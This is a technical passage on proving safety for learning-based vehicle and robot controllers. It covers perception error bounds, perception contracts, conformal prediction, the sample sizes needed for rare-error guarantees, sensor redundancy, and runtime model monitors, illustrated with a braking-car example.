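These violations do not contradict the theorem, because it assumes that the error bound always holds. The fitted bound held for 99 per cent of 500 test states. If the error had an independent 1 per cent chance of exceeding the bound at each of the 30 steps in a run, it would do so at least once in about a quarter of runs. Far fewer runs ended in a violation, so exceeding the bound often does not lead to one.

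The method also had no violations in simulation with a quadrotor that used its own camera, but the planner that assumed perfect measurements had none either. A humanoid robot with 59 state variables completed a simulated backflip in every run, using joint and position sensors instead of a camera. Leeman and colleagues could handle so many variables because the guarantee covers only states near one planned trajectory, and only until that trajectory ends. The car's plan took 3.6 seconds to compute for a 4.5-second drive, so the planner in this form is too slow to check a learning agent's actions ten times a second. The experiments used it as the controller instead.

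### A policy that sees the image and a filter that sees positions

A reinforcement learning agent can learn directly from camera images even if the safety function cannot use them. Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give the whole image to the policy, while the filter uses only the positions of hazards. At every step, the program

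1. runs an object detector on the image to find the hazards;
2. checks the policy's proposed action against their positions;
3. replaces a rejected action with a random verified one.

Only objects that matter for safety need a trained detector, because the policy can learn about everything else from the image. In one test game, the agent collects crosses and avoids circles. The detector locates the agent and the circles, and the policy finds the crosses by itself. The researchers trained the detector on artificial images made by pasting one picture of each object onto a background. They verified the rule for accepting actions with the theorem prover KeYmaera X.

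The proof makes the following assumptions about the detector:

- it locates every safety-relevant object to within a distance ε;
- there is a known upper limit on the number of these objects;
- the positions it reports change from one image to the next only in ways that the model of the motion allows.

Suppose a parked car's detector places a stationary obstacle at 35.5 m and then at 36.5 m. Both readings may be within the error bound, but no model of two stationary objects allows the gap between them to change by 1 m, so the engineer would have to add such jumps to the model.

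The theorem concludes that the reported positions always meet the safety requirement. To make the true positions safe as well, the requirement needs a margin. For a vehicle approaching a stationary obstacle, the paper's rule is

2B(gap − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv),

where B is the braking deceleration, a the proposed acceleration and T the length of a step. With the numbers for the braking car and ε = 1 m, the gap must exceed 37.0 m, as in the table above. The rule treats the speed v as exact. If the program computed the speed from two gap readings 0.1 s apart, each off by up to 1 m, the result could be wrong by 20 m/s.

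Hunt and colleagues compared the filtered agent with the same algorithm, PPO, without a filter. The figures are medians of at least four runs.

| Task | Unsafe actions without filter | With filter | Final reward without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect crosses, avoid circles | 7,500 | 0 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Follow another car | 13,983 | 0 | 529 | 967 |
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 3,733 | 0 | 0.233 | 0.228 |
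| Clean up messes among obstacles | 3,819 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.225 |

In the last task, hitting an obstacle creates new messes that the agent can earn rewards for cleaning up, so the reward encourages collisions. The filter prevented every collision without reducing the reward. However, the images were simple drawings with objects of constant size, and locating every hazard is much harder on a real road, though Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild and reasonable for most practical systems.

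### Obstacles the detector misses

The detector in these experiments reports an object only where it assigns a probability of at least 0.5, and the filter checks only reported objects. If the detector assigns a pedestrian a probability of 0.49, the filter treats that part of the road as empty.

No finite margin can correct for a missed obstacle. Suppose the filter adds a margin of m metres, so that a car travelling at 20 m/s may accelerate if the measured gap is at least 36.0 + m metres. If the detector misses an obstacle 20 m ahead and reports the next one, the measured gap can exceed this threshold however large m is, and the filter will then approve the acceleration. If there is no other obstacle, the measured gap is infinite. The assumption that the detector locates every object to within ε rules out missed obstacles, so it is much stronger than a limit on the error for the objects the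 detector finds.

A weaker assumption is that the detector never misses an obstacle within a certain range, such as 60 m. The filter can then act as if an obstacle always stood at the end of that range. With brakes that deliver 6 m/s² and no other errors, the car could travel at up to 26.2 m/s (94 km/h). If fog reduced the range to 20 m, the limit would fall to 14.9 m/s (54 km/h), provided the system recognized the fog.

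## Verifying that perception stays within its error bound

The car in the previous section could accelerate at a measured gap of 38.8 m because its sensors were never off by more than 1 m or 0.5 m/s. If a camera and a neural network supply the measurement, someone has to show that these limits hold for every image the camera might take.

Even stating precisely what such a proof would have to show is hard. The braking car's state consists of its speed and its gap to the obstacle. A picture of the obstacle also depends on the obstacle's shape and paint, the sun, the rain and any dirt on the lens, none of which are in the state. No equation gives the image for each state of the world, so nobody can write down the set of images for which the network must be correct.

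Geometry supplies a small part of the missing equation. An object of height H at distance d appears fH/d pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, an obstacle 1.5 m tall appears 41.7 pixels tall at 36 m. A program can calculate the distance from the height it measures in the image. If it measures one pixel too few, it overestimates the distance by 0.9 m at 36 m, but by only 0.07 m at 10 m.

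This calculation works only if the program knows the car's true height. A sports car 1.2 m tall at 36 m appears 33.3 pixels tall, and a program that expects a height of 1.5 m would place it 45 m away. The error would be 9 m, nine times the 1 m bound established on taller cars.

### Perception contracts

One can treat the camera and its software as a black box and describe only the estimates that come out. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, do this with a perception contract, which assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of estimates. It must meet two conditions:

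- whenever the true state is x, the estimate lies in M(x), under all permitted lighting and weather;
- the system stays safe even if the estimate at every step is the worst one in M(x).

Larger sets make the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. A contract that allowed the camera to report any gap would always hold, but no car could be proved safe under it. If both conditions hold, the real estimate is always covered by the safety proof, so by induction the real system never leaves the reachable set computed from M.

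Li and colleagues test the first condition on data and prove the second by reachability analysis, so they never have to analyse the network itself. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample states and conditions, run the perception software on the resulting images and record its estimates.
2. Fit a function to the estimates to get the centre of M(x), then fit a radius that contains a chosen share of them.
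3. Compute the reachable set with M in place of the camera.
4. If part of this set leaves the safe region, split the starting states into smaller sets, drop the conditions with large errors and start again.
5. If at some moment the whole set lies outside the safe region, report these starting states and conditions as a counterexample.

In the first study, a simulated aircraft with six state variables approached a runway from about 2.3 km away. A neural network located the runway markings in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turned their positions into an estimate of the aircraft's position and orientation. The aircraft had to stay inside a corridor that narrowed towards the touchdown point. Li and colleagues varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun.

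For 99.9 per cent confidence that the contract contained at least 90 per cent of estimates, the verification needed about 34,000 samples; it used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, the reachable set fitted inside the corridor, and the contract contained 92.4 per cent of the sampled estimates.

Many of the conditions that the algorithm dropped were very dim or very bright. It also dropped some conditions with nearly normal brightness and the sun at 14 to 23 degrees, where glare prevented the network from finding the markings. In dimmer surroundings, sunlight from the same angles made the estimates reliable. Eight of ten simulated landings under dropped conditions left the corridor, while all 30 under accepted conditions stayed inside it.

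In the second study, a simulated drone with 12 state variables flew through a series of gates in photorealistic scenes with fog and dim light. The drone's perception was so sensitive to these conditions that Li and colleagues lowered the target share of estimates within the contract to 70 per cent. The final contract contained 72.4 per cent of the sampled estimates. All 20 flights under accepted conditions were safe, compared with one of 20 under dropped conditions.

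The safety proof requires the contract to contain every estimate. During the 30 successful landings, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of 14 per landing. One aircraft left the reachable set but stayed in the corridor. The 30 successes show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in ten. The method is more reliable for finding dangerous conditions, because eight failures in ten landings are strong evidence of a problem.

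### Modelling how an image forms

If a program could produce the image for each state, a verifier could follow a whole set of states around the control loop, from state to image to action to next state. Linear bounds like those used for learned safety functions can do this. The result applies to a real system only as far as the program's images match the real camera's.

*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) builds the image from movable cut-outs. In Acrobot, a simulated task with a two-link arm, one cut-out shows the first link and rotates with its joint. The other shows the second link, which rotates with its own joint and also moves with the end of the first. If a joint angle lies between 40 and 45 degrees, for example, the method bounds each pixel's brightness above and below with linear functions of the angle.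 It then layers the cut-outs and passes the pixel bounds through the controller and the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.

Most earlier work on verifying networks allows each pixel to change by a small amount. Estornell and colleagues point out that turning a camera slightly can change every pixel, so the allowed change would have to be too large to be useful.

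With colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the image for one time step took 4 seconds for a pendulum, 17 for a cart balancing a pole and 26 for Acrobot. The state bounds also widened over successive steps. Cut-outs suit tasks whose images consist of a few rigid shapes on a fixed background. On a road, shadows, reflections and perspective also change the image, and Estornell and colleagues acknowledge that real scenes would need further guarantees.

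A network can also learn to generate the image. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, tested this on a task similar to the braking example. In the driving simulator CARLA, a vehicle approaches a stopped one from 6 to 8 m away at just over 6 m/s, and a network controls how hard it brakes based on a 96 × 96 pixel image. The vehicle must end up within 3.5 m of the stopped one without hitting it.

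Earlier image generators took random numbers as input to make their pictures more varied. A verifier has to allow for every combination of these numbers, including those that produce images no camera would take. Geng and colleagues removed the random input, so each state gives exactly one image. In the braking task, they also changed the training to penalize images that made the controller brake differently than it did on the simulator's own images. Together, the two changes narrowed the computed range of the safety margin from 1.83 to 0.48 m on average.

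A more precise verifier narrowed the range further. On the same task, the standard verifier gave an average range of 0.62 m in about two seconds, and the most precise one gave 0.21 m in two and a half minutes.

The proof covers a car that uses the generator's pictures. In the braking task, its path differed from that of a car using the simulator's pictures by an average of 4.45 per cent of each state variable's range, compared with less than 1 per cent in three simpler tasks. The average error in the brake command was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The brakes in this task can add up to 10 m/s² of deceleration, so that corresponds to an error of up to 0.25 m/s².

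A small average error does not rule out a large error on some image, just as it did not for a learned barrier function. A disturbance set could cover the difference between the two kinds of picture, but someone would have to bound that difference for every state. The simulator's pictures also differ from a real camera's, and that difference would need its own bound.

### A pose estimator with a calculated bound

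*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) derives the image from optics instead of learning it. The method applies to flat objects of known shape, such as traffic signs and runway markings. For each camera pose (position and orientation), a program projects the object's corners onto the image and fills in the pixels between them to produce a black-and-white picture.

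They use these pictures to train a network that estimates the pose, and then test it on a regular grid of poses. Their theorem bounds the error at every pose in the region by

(η + δ)(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε,

where

- ε is the largest error on the grid;
- η is the grid spacing;
- δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image;
- L₁ and L₂ limit how fast the image changes with the pose, and the estimate with the image.

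Every pose is close to a pose on the grid, so its image should be similar to a tested image, and the network should give a similar estimate. If up to n pixels of a real image are wrong, the error bound increases by L₂√n.

For a road sign about 40 cm across, seen from 0.35 to 1.5 m away, the largest error among about 1.6 million grid poses was 375 mm, and the calculated bound was 434 mm. For miniature runway markings seen from 1.2 to 4 m away, the largest error was 1,963 mm and the bound was 2,033 mm. A possible error of 2 m at a distance of 4 m or less is far too large for most purposes. Almost all of the bound comes from the network's own worst errors, to which the theorem adds only a small margin.

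The median errors were much smaller, at 57 mm for the sign and 128 mm for the markings. A conventional geometric method reached 3.7 mm on the sign, but it found no usable pose in 16 per cent of images, and its orientation estimates were sometimes off by as much as 66 degrees.

The proof has a gap because it requires a finite L₁, which Santa Cruz and colleagues set to 1, and no finite value is correct. A pixel in a black-and-white image switches abruptly, so even the tiniest movement can change the image by a whole pixel. The accuracy tests on synthetic images could not have revealed an error in the bound, because the test poses came from the same grid that determined ε. A corrected proof would have to bound the number of pixels that can switch between neighbouring grid poses.

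Santa Cruz and colleagues also compared their pictures with images from a real event camera, which records changes in brightness. At full resolution, the corners of the sign were up to about 3 pixels from where the model placed them. In a test with other objects in view, the estimates shown stayed within the bound. The guarantee depends on the number of wrong pixels staying within a limit, and a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting can push the number above that limit.

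### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction derives an error bound from recorded errors, without a model of the image. The engineer compares N estimates with the true values, sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 recorded perception errors and α = 0.05, the bound is the 95th smallest error. A new error is no larger than this bound with a probability of at least 1 − α, or 95%, if the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, as with the braking tests for a conformant model.

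A safe stop requires the bound to hold at every step, and the errors at successive steps are related. The simplest solution is to divide the allowed failure probability, α, among the steps. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 34 steps, so 95 per cent confidence for the whole stop requires about 99.85 per cent at each step. That takes at least 679 recorded stops, and with only 679, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded there. Wide bounds make the reachable set grow quickly.

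*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) reduces this conservatism by letting the bound depend on the state. A single bound for the camera that measures an obstacle's height would have to be at least 0.9 m to cover a one-pixel error at 36 m. The same bound would apply when the obstacle is 10 m away, where 0.07 m would be enough, so the car would stop almost a metre too early.

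The method divides the states into regions and calculates an error bound for each. A genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection, chooses regions that keep the bounds tight. Reachability analysis then uses the bound for the region the state is in. If the reachable set extends over several regions, the calculation splits into branches, and the program merges overlapping branches to keep their number manageable.

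Geng and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that climbs a hill using camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car. The racing car used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In both tests, the method produced significantly smaller reachable sets than an earlier method whose bounds varied with time.

The recorded runs must come from the same controller and the same distribution of starting states as later runs. Every policy update during training violates this requirement, as it did for conformant models. Separate bounds for each region should reduce the problem, but the policy still determines which states occur within a region. An engineer can freeze the policy and collect new data, but the resulting guarantee covers only the finished system, not its training.

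### What a low error rate costs in samples

Testing an error bound for rare errors takes a lot of data, whatever method produced the bound. If a car makes 36,000 decisions an hour and the true state lies within the bound for 99 per cent of them, it lies outside about 360 times an hour.

Suppose the limit is 0.001 misses an hour, or one in a thousand hours. The probability of a miss per decision may then be at most 0.001/36,000 = 2.8 × 10⁻⁸. If the true probability p were higher, n independent samples would all be free of misses with a probability of at most (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this must fall to 0.05, which requires

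n ≈ 3/p = 1.1 × 10⁸ samples.

If one of the samples is a miss, the number required rises to about 1.7 × 10⁸. The sample-size formula that Li and colleagues use would require about 2 × 10¹⁵ samples to distinguish such a small rate from zero, because it applies to any rate and is inefficient for rare events.

Recording 1.1 × 10⁸ images at ten a second takes 3,000 hours. But a car at 20 m/s moves only 2 m between images, so consecutive images look almost the same and are not independent. If only one image every ten seconds counts as a new sample, the test takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous driving for one car. Someone also has to measure the true gap for each image with a more accurate instrument.

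Most misses would not cause a crash, since the car is often far from any obstacle. An engineer could set a higher limit, but would need evidence of how often a miss is dangerous. That frequency also depends on the trained policy, which may drive closer to obstacles than the test drivers did.

Using two independent sensing channels, such as a camera and a radar, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued for self-driving cars in 2017. If each channel misses with probability q and the misses are independent, both miss with probability q². To keep q² below 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, q must be below 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and showing this takes about 18,000 error-free samples per channel.

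| Misses allowed per hour | Probability per decision | Samples with one channel | Samples per channel with two independent channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10⁻² | 299 | 29 |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 108,000 | 570 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 108 million | 18,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 108 billion | 570,000 |

The numbers for two channels give 95 per cent confidence in each channel separately. For 95 per cent confidence in both together, the 18,000 rises to about 22,000.

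The saving also depends on how the filter combines the channels. It must accept only actions that are safe for every state consistent with either channel's output. For the braking car, it must use the shorter of the two gaps. The filter then overestimates the gap only if both channels do, but a false alarm from either channel can make the car brake.

### Why independence needs evidence

Suppose heavy spray blinds the camera and the radar together once in every 10,000 decisions. Each channel could still meet its limit of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, but both would miss at the same time 3.6 times an hour, or 3,600 times as often as allowed.

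If each channel misses with probability q and the correlation between their misses is r, both miss with a probability of about q² + rq. With q = 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, a correlation of only 0.00017 makes this probability twice what it would be if the misses were independent. Measuring such a small correlation requires counting how often both channels miss, which again takes on the order of 10⁸ samples.

Engineers therefore need physical reasons to expect the channels to fail independently. Low sun can dazzle a camera without affecting a radar, so glare should not cause both to miss an object. Two cameras from different manufacturers would be a poor choice, because the same glare could affect both. The channels should also not share a power supply, clock or software, because a fault in any of these could affect both at once. Two networks trained on the same data may have learned the same mistakes.

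### Changed conditions and attacks

The calculations above assume that future images come from the same conditions as the samples. Suppose a test covers only ordinary daylight and records no misses, but 1 per cent of later driving takes place in glare, where the camera misses in one decision out of a hundred. The car would then have 360 misses in each hour of glare, or 3.6 an hour averaged over all driving. Further testing in ordinary daylight would not reveal these misses.

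Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply only while the distribution of samples stays the same. That distribution can change without any visible change in the scene. For example, a longer camera delay alone made the error estimates unreliable for the quadcopter that landed on a pad.

One response is to permit operation only in conditions that the tests covered. The landing study produced a map of such conditions, and an aircraft could check some of them without its neural network. It could calculate the angle of the sun from the time, its position and its heading, and measure the brightness with a light meter. These checks would detect the glare in the study, but nobody can list every condition that might affect a camera.

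Error statistics from ordinary images give no assurance against an attacker. An image that fools the network might occur only once in 10¹² ordinary images, but an attacker needs to find only one and can then reuse it. Finding one can be easy, because the calculation used in training to reduce the network's error can also identify which pixels to change to increase it. Attacks can also use physical objects. Santa Cruz and colleagues give the example of a sign-recognition network that misreads a stop sign.

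A worst-case limit on the number of wrong pixels applies regardless of why they are wrong. If the gap in the proof by Santa Cruz and colleagues were closed, their bound would hold under attack as long as the attacker altered no more pixels than the limit allowed. A large sticker across the sign could exceed that limit.

Spoofing feeds a sensor false signals from outside. Lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, so an extra 67 nanoseconds adds 10 m to the measured distance. If the sensor keeps only the strongest echo, a false pulse can cause this error by arriving 67 nanoseconds after the true echo and being stronger. If the true gap is 30 m, the car would measure 40 m and allow acceleration even though it can no longer stop in time.

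A second sensor makes the attack harder because the attacker has to fool both. But one attacker can interfere with both at once, so the channels no longer fail independently. The sample sizes for two channels therefore do not apply here, and no number of ordinary drives can measure the probability of an attack.

### Reducing what perception has to prove

A correction can remove systematic errors before the filter uses the estimate. Suppose tests show that a camera always overestimates distances by 4 to 6 per cent. At a true gap of 36 m, the raw estimate can be up to 2.2 m too long. Dividing every estimate by 1.05 reduces the largest error to about 0.34 m, so the car needs less extra distance. A perception contract already contains the information for this correction, because the centre of M(x) shows where the estimates for a given state tend to lie.

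The correction needs its own test on new data. If a mechanic replaces the lens and the camera becomes accurate, the same division makes every estimate about 5 per cent too short, so the system keeps more distance than it needs. If the new lens makes the camera underestimate distances, the correction adds to that error. The correction also cannot recover an obstacle that the camera did not detect.

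Santa Cruz and colleagues also suggest narrowing their wide bounds by combining successive images with a prediction of the vehicle's motion, as in the previous section.

A more radical solution is to keep the camera out of the safety decision. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) proposes an architecture called FEARL, which divides a robot's policy into a controller and a safety module. The controller is a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data such as text and images. It interprets the camera images and the instructions, and passes the safety module a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The safety module, a small network with two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with readings from simple sensors and chooses the action.

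The safety requirement refers only to the simple sensors. For example, if the lidar reading shows an obstacle close ahead, the module must not drive forwards. Verification covers every list of numbers the controller could send, so the requirement holds even if the foundation model completely misinterprets the image. Hunt and colleagues also separated the policy's image from the filter's measurements, but their filter needed an object detector to find the hazards in that image.

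The verifier looks for regions of the safety module's inputs where every action meets the requirement. The robot executes actions directly inside these regions, while a shield checks each action during operation elsewhere. Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations with the shield in simulations of a simple two-dimensional arena, indoor navigation and outdoor navigation. They also transferred the indoor policy to a physical robot without retraining it.

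The verification covers far more inputs than the learned safety functions described earlier, up to 131 in the outdoor task, but its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees only that, with a chosen probability, at most a small share of the approved region is unsafe. Corsi and colleagues bound the rate of violations by multiplying this share by the size of the region and by how strongly the policy concentrates on particular input values. If the share is 0.001 and the policy visits some input values 1,000 times as often as an even spread would, the bound can reach 100 per cent and so provide no guarantee.

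The simple sensors also need their own error bounds. The indoor robot's lidar sends 11 beams across 180 degrees and measures up to 3 m. If the beams are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones are 0.94 m apart at that range and 0.31 m apart at 1 m. A chair leg can stand between two beams, and the verified module would then drive the robot towards it. The short range also limits speed. A car that relied on this sensor and braked at 6 m/s², with no other errors, could travel at no more than about 5.4 m/s (20 km/h).

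## Judging a claim of provable safety

A proof of safety has the form "if these assumptions hold, the system never leaves the safe set". The conclusion usually appears in the abstract, while some of the assumptions may appear only in a remark or an appendix. A reviewer can find most of them by asking six questions in order:

1. What exactly is the safe set? A system can meet its stated requirement and still do damage that the requirement leaves out.
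2. Which model does the proof assume, and what shows that it covers the real system? Recorded tests are some evidence. A simulator that runs the same equations as the proof is none.
3. Does the proof cover the safety function φ over a whole region, or did someone only sample it?
4. Does the proof survive discrete time steps, rounding and a solver that fails?
5. Does the proof assume that the system knows its state exactly?
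6. From which starting states does the guarantee hold, and for how long?

Even time steps and rounding can invalidate the proof for the braking car. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s and then brakes at 6 m/s², it needs 36.013 m to stop. A program that rounded this distance to 36.0 m would let the car accelerate when the obstacle was 36.0 m away, and the car would hit it at 0.4 m/s.

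The barrier condition with γ = 10 per second has the same error for a different reason. At a gap of 36.0 m it permits exactly 2 m/s², but it constrains rates only at that instant, while the car holds the acceleration for a tenth of a second. Setting γ to 9 removes the error at this speed. A bump at 0.4 m/s does little harm, but the size of the error in another system is unknown until someone calculates it.

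### A proof for a vehicle with known dynamics

Yun and colleagues prove a safety theorem for PS2-RL, which simulates a backup policy at every step and corrects the task policy's action so that the backup stays available. The theorem has two main conditions. The small base set around the equilibrium must be invariant under its own controller, and the backup policy must be able to bring the system safely from every starting state to the base set within the prediction time. When the theorem's conditions hold, the corrected policy stays in the safe set at every future time step, whatever action the task network proposes.

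In the published guarantee for the quadrotor, the safe set is everything below a ceiling at 3 m. The loop that the quadrotor has to fly comes within 0.5 m of the ground, but the safe set has no floor, so a quadrotor that flew into the ground would count as safe. The method could in principle include a floor, since it also worked with two walls.

The model is exact and deterministic, and the policy receives the true state. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics, camera input and tests on hardware as future work. These assumptions matter most near the ceiling, where the filter may approve a plan that only just stays below it. A gust that accelerated the quadrotor upwards at 1 m/s² for half a second would lift it another 12.5 cm.

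The theorem doesn't require a verified neural network, but the base set does need a proof. Yun and colleagues give numbers showing that the set is small enough to satisfy the ceiling and actuator limits. The set must also remain invariant under the nonlinear dynamics, and they prove that a small enough ellipsoid exists but give no figure showing that theirs is small enough. It probably is, since the quadrotor's ellipsoid is well within the actuators' limits, but a reviewer should ask for the calculation.

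The proof also assumes that the constraints hold at every moment of the simulated flight, but the program checks them only every 0.02 s. The quadrotor could therefore be below the ceiling at two successive checks and above it in between. Its thrust can accelerate it at up to four times gravity, so upside down, with gravity adding to the thrust, it can accelerate downwards at about 49 m/s². This means it can rise above the ceiling between checks by at most 49 × 0.02²/8 m, or about 2.5 mm. Lowering the ceiling in the software by 3 mm would cover this.

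The controller holds each action for 0.02 s, as the car did for 0.1 s, and this is harder to account for. Yun and colleagues cite earlier results that the guarantee still holds if the controller acts fast enough, but they don't work out whether 50 times a second is fast enough for this quadrotor. The calculation of how an action changes the simulated flight also assumes that the backup behaves smoothly, but the backup switches abruptly from a network to a linear controller at the edge of the base set.

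The solver adds a smaller error. Its tolerance for the quadrotor is 0.0005. If this limits how far the solver may violate each inequality, the barrier function for the ceiling can settle at most about 0.1 mm below zero. The solver also stops after 30 iterations, and an unfinished answer could be much worse. A program could check each answer against the inequalities and, if it fails, use the backup policy's action, which in theory always satisfies them.

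Before each episode, Yun and colleagues simulated the backup policy from the proposed starting state and discarded the state if the backup failed. This is legitimate, and an operator could do the same before take-off. But the perfect safety record doesn't cover the discarded states.

The experiments cover much less than the theorem does. Each quadrotor episode lasted about two seconds and began within 0.1 m of the same point in each direction. For any one of the ten trained policies, 1,000 episodes without a violation show, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such flights violate the ceiling. The experiments are good evidence that the program works as intended and that the quadrotor tracks the loop well. They can't reveal an error in the model, because the simulator and the filter use the same model. Violations were also recorded only at sampled instants, so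 a brief one between samples would not be counted.

### A proof for a camera with a statistical error bound

Geng and colleagues also assume that the equations of motion are known exactly for their simulated car, which climbs a hill using camera images. But the controller receives an estimate equal to the true quantity plus an unknown error. They bound that error with conformal prediction and then compute the reachable sets.

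Part of the guarantee is a proof that covers every state and every perception error within certain bounds. The program achieves this by representing each set with polynomials and an interval that contains the approximation error. The bounds come from samples, so the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the computed sets contain the car's state at every step up to a fixed time.

The probability refers to a random run, so a 95 per cent guarantee can be true even if 3 per cent of runs start where the sun blinds the camera and all of these fail. Yun and colleagues' theorem instead covers each certified starting state individually.

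Like the average coverage of a conformant model, the probability also accounts for the chance of getting an unlucky set of recordings. In the simplest version of conformal prediction, with 99 recorded runs and a target of 95 per cent, the true coverage for a particular set is typically within about two percentage points of the target.

The tighter reachable sets in the experiments make it easier to prove a system safe, but they are not evidence that the camera's errors will keep the same distribution after the tests.

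### Adding up the failure probabilities

A real system with a camera needs a model, a safety function and an error bound for perception, and each may come with its own probability of failure. If all three hold throughout a run, the proof applies and there is no accident. An accident therefore requires at least one of them to fail, so

P(accident) ≤ P(model fails) + P(safety function fails) + P(perception fails).

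Suppose that the brakes fall short of the model in at most 2 per cent of runs, that φ is wrong at some point in at most 1 per cent, and that the perception error exceeds its bound in at most 5 per cent. Then at most 8 per cent of runs can end in an accident, however the failures are related. At these maximum rates, at least one failure would occur in about 7.8 per cent of runs if the failures were independent, and in 5 per cent if they overlapped as much as possible.

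The three figures must cover the same period of operation. At 36,000 decisions an hour, a perception failure rate of one in a million per decision amounts to up to 3.6 per cent per hour, which is 36 times a model failure rate of one in a thousand per hour. The figures must also describe the finished policy in operation, so a certificate for randomly drawn states cannot provide the 1 per cent figure for φ.

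The chances of error in statistical tests add up in the same way. If separate tests establish each of the three limits with 95 per cent confidence, the confidence that all three are correct could be as low as 85 per cent.

Proving φ correct would reduce its share from 1 per cent to zero and the total from 8 per cent to 7. If nobody has measured how often the brakes fall short, that term could be anything up to 100 per cent, and so could the total, however good the other two figures are. The claim must then be conditional, such as "if the brakes perform as modelled, at most 6 per cent of runs end in an accident". Both results above are conditional in this way. For a real quadrotor, Yun and colleagues give no probability for errors in the model or the state estimate, and Geng and colleagues give none for errors in the equations of motion.

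### Monitors that check the model

Some assumptions can be checked while the system runs. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, attached two monitors to a learning agent. The controller monitor serves the same function as φ, checking whether the safety proof allows the proposed action. The model monitor checks whether the result of the step just completed was possible under the model.

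Suppose the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s when the controller commands full braking, which in the model gives a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, the speed should be at most 19.4 m/s. If it is 19.6 m/s, the model monitor raises an alarm. The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives both checks from the model and proves them correct, so nobody has to guess which deviations matter.

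If every step so far has passed the model monitor, every state so far has been safe, but this doesn't guarantee that future states will be. For example, an hour of cruising without an alarm provides no evidence about a car's brakes, because the car hasn't used them.

After an alarm, the agent in the 2018 method stops pursuing its task and tries to learn how to return to states that the model describes. No proof covers this recovery, and an agent that learns by trial and error in an unfamiliar situation can crash.

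### Several candidate models

Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to cases where the designer doesn't know which of several models is correct. Each candidate has its own safety proof and its own two monitors. At every step, the program

1. removes every model that could not have produced the last observation;
2. allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

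If one candidate model is correct, the system never leaves the safe set. The correct model always matches the observations, so the program never removes it, and every action passes the correct model's check.

Suppose the car's brakes deliver exactly 4, 6 or 8 m/s², depending on the road. At first the car must allow for braking of only 4 m/s², so when travelling at 20 m/s it needs a gap of 53.0 m to accelerate. If it then brakes fully for a tenth of a second and loses 0.6 m/s, only the 6 m/s² model fits, and the required gap falls to 36.0 m. One version of the algorithm chooses actions to distinguish between the models. It is certain to find the correct model eventually if every state offers, for each wrong model, a safe action that rules it out.

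The guarantee also requires at least one action that is safe under all the remaining models, and there may be none if the models disagree about where an obstacle is. It also requires the correct model to be on the list. If the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car loses 0.5 m/s and the program removes all three models. In the algorithm as published, every action is then allowed, because no model remains to rule any out. A real implementation would have to treat an empty list as an alarm. Using ranges, such as 4 to 5, 5 to 6 and 6 to 8 m/s², avoids gaps between the models, but brakes that deliver 3 m/s² would still empty the list.

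Measurement error slows the process down. If each speed reading can be off by 0.5 m/s, the measured loss of speed can be off by 1 m/s. The car then has to brake for more than a second to reliably distinguish a deceleration of 6 m/s² from one of 4 m/s².

A change in the road is more serious, because the program doesn't restore a model it has removed. If it ruled out weak brakes on a dry road, it would still rely on strong ones after it started to rain. When separate tasks run in sequence, Fulton and Platzer restore all the models at the start of each task. This is safe only if every possible end state of one task is a safe starting state for the next.

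They tested the method on a simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor, constant within each episode, multiplied the acceleration. It caused no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while the 2018 method caused 204. The correct factor was among the candidates, as the theorem requires. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so the proof did not cover the code that ran, although they point to a verified way of generating such code.

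Some later work omits the model monitor. The filter of Hunt and colleagues, which takes object positions from camera images, uses only a controller monitor, so it would not detect weak brakes. *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) outlines a plan for research on programs that would adjust the model's assumptions during operation.

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, update the filter during training, which can make it less conservative as the agent learns. Their backup policy consists of simple linear rules, which a program can verify again after each update. The neural network needs no verification, because the filter allows its action only if every possible next state lies in the backup's invariant set. But the designer supplies the worst-case bound that determines which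 next states count as possible, and the method assumes that the real system always stays within that bound.

### Whether the alarm comes early enough

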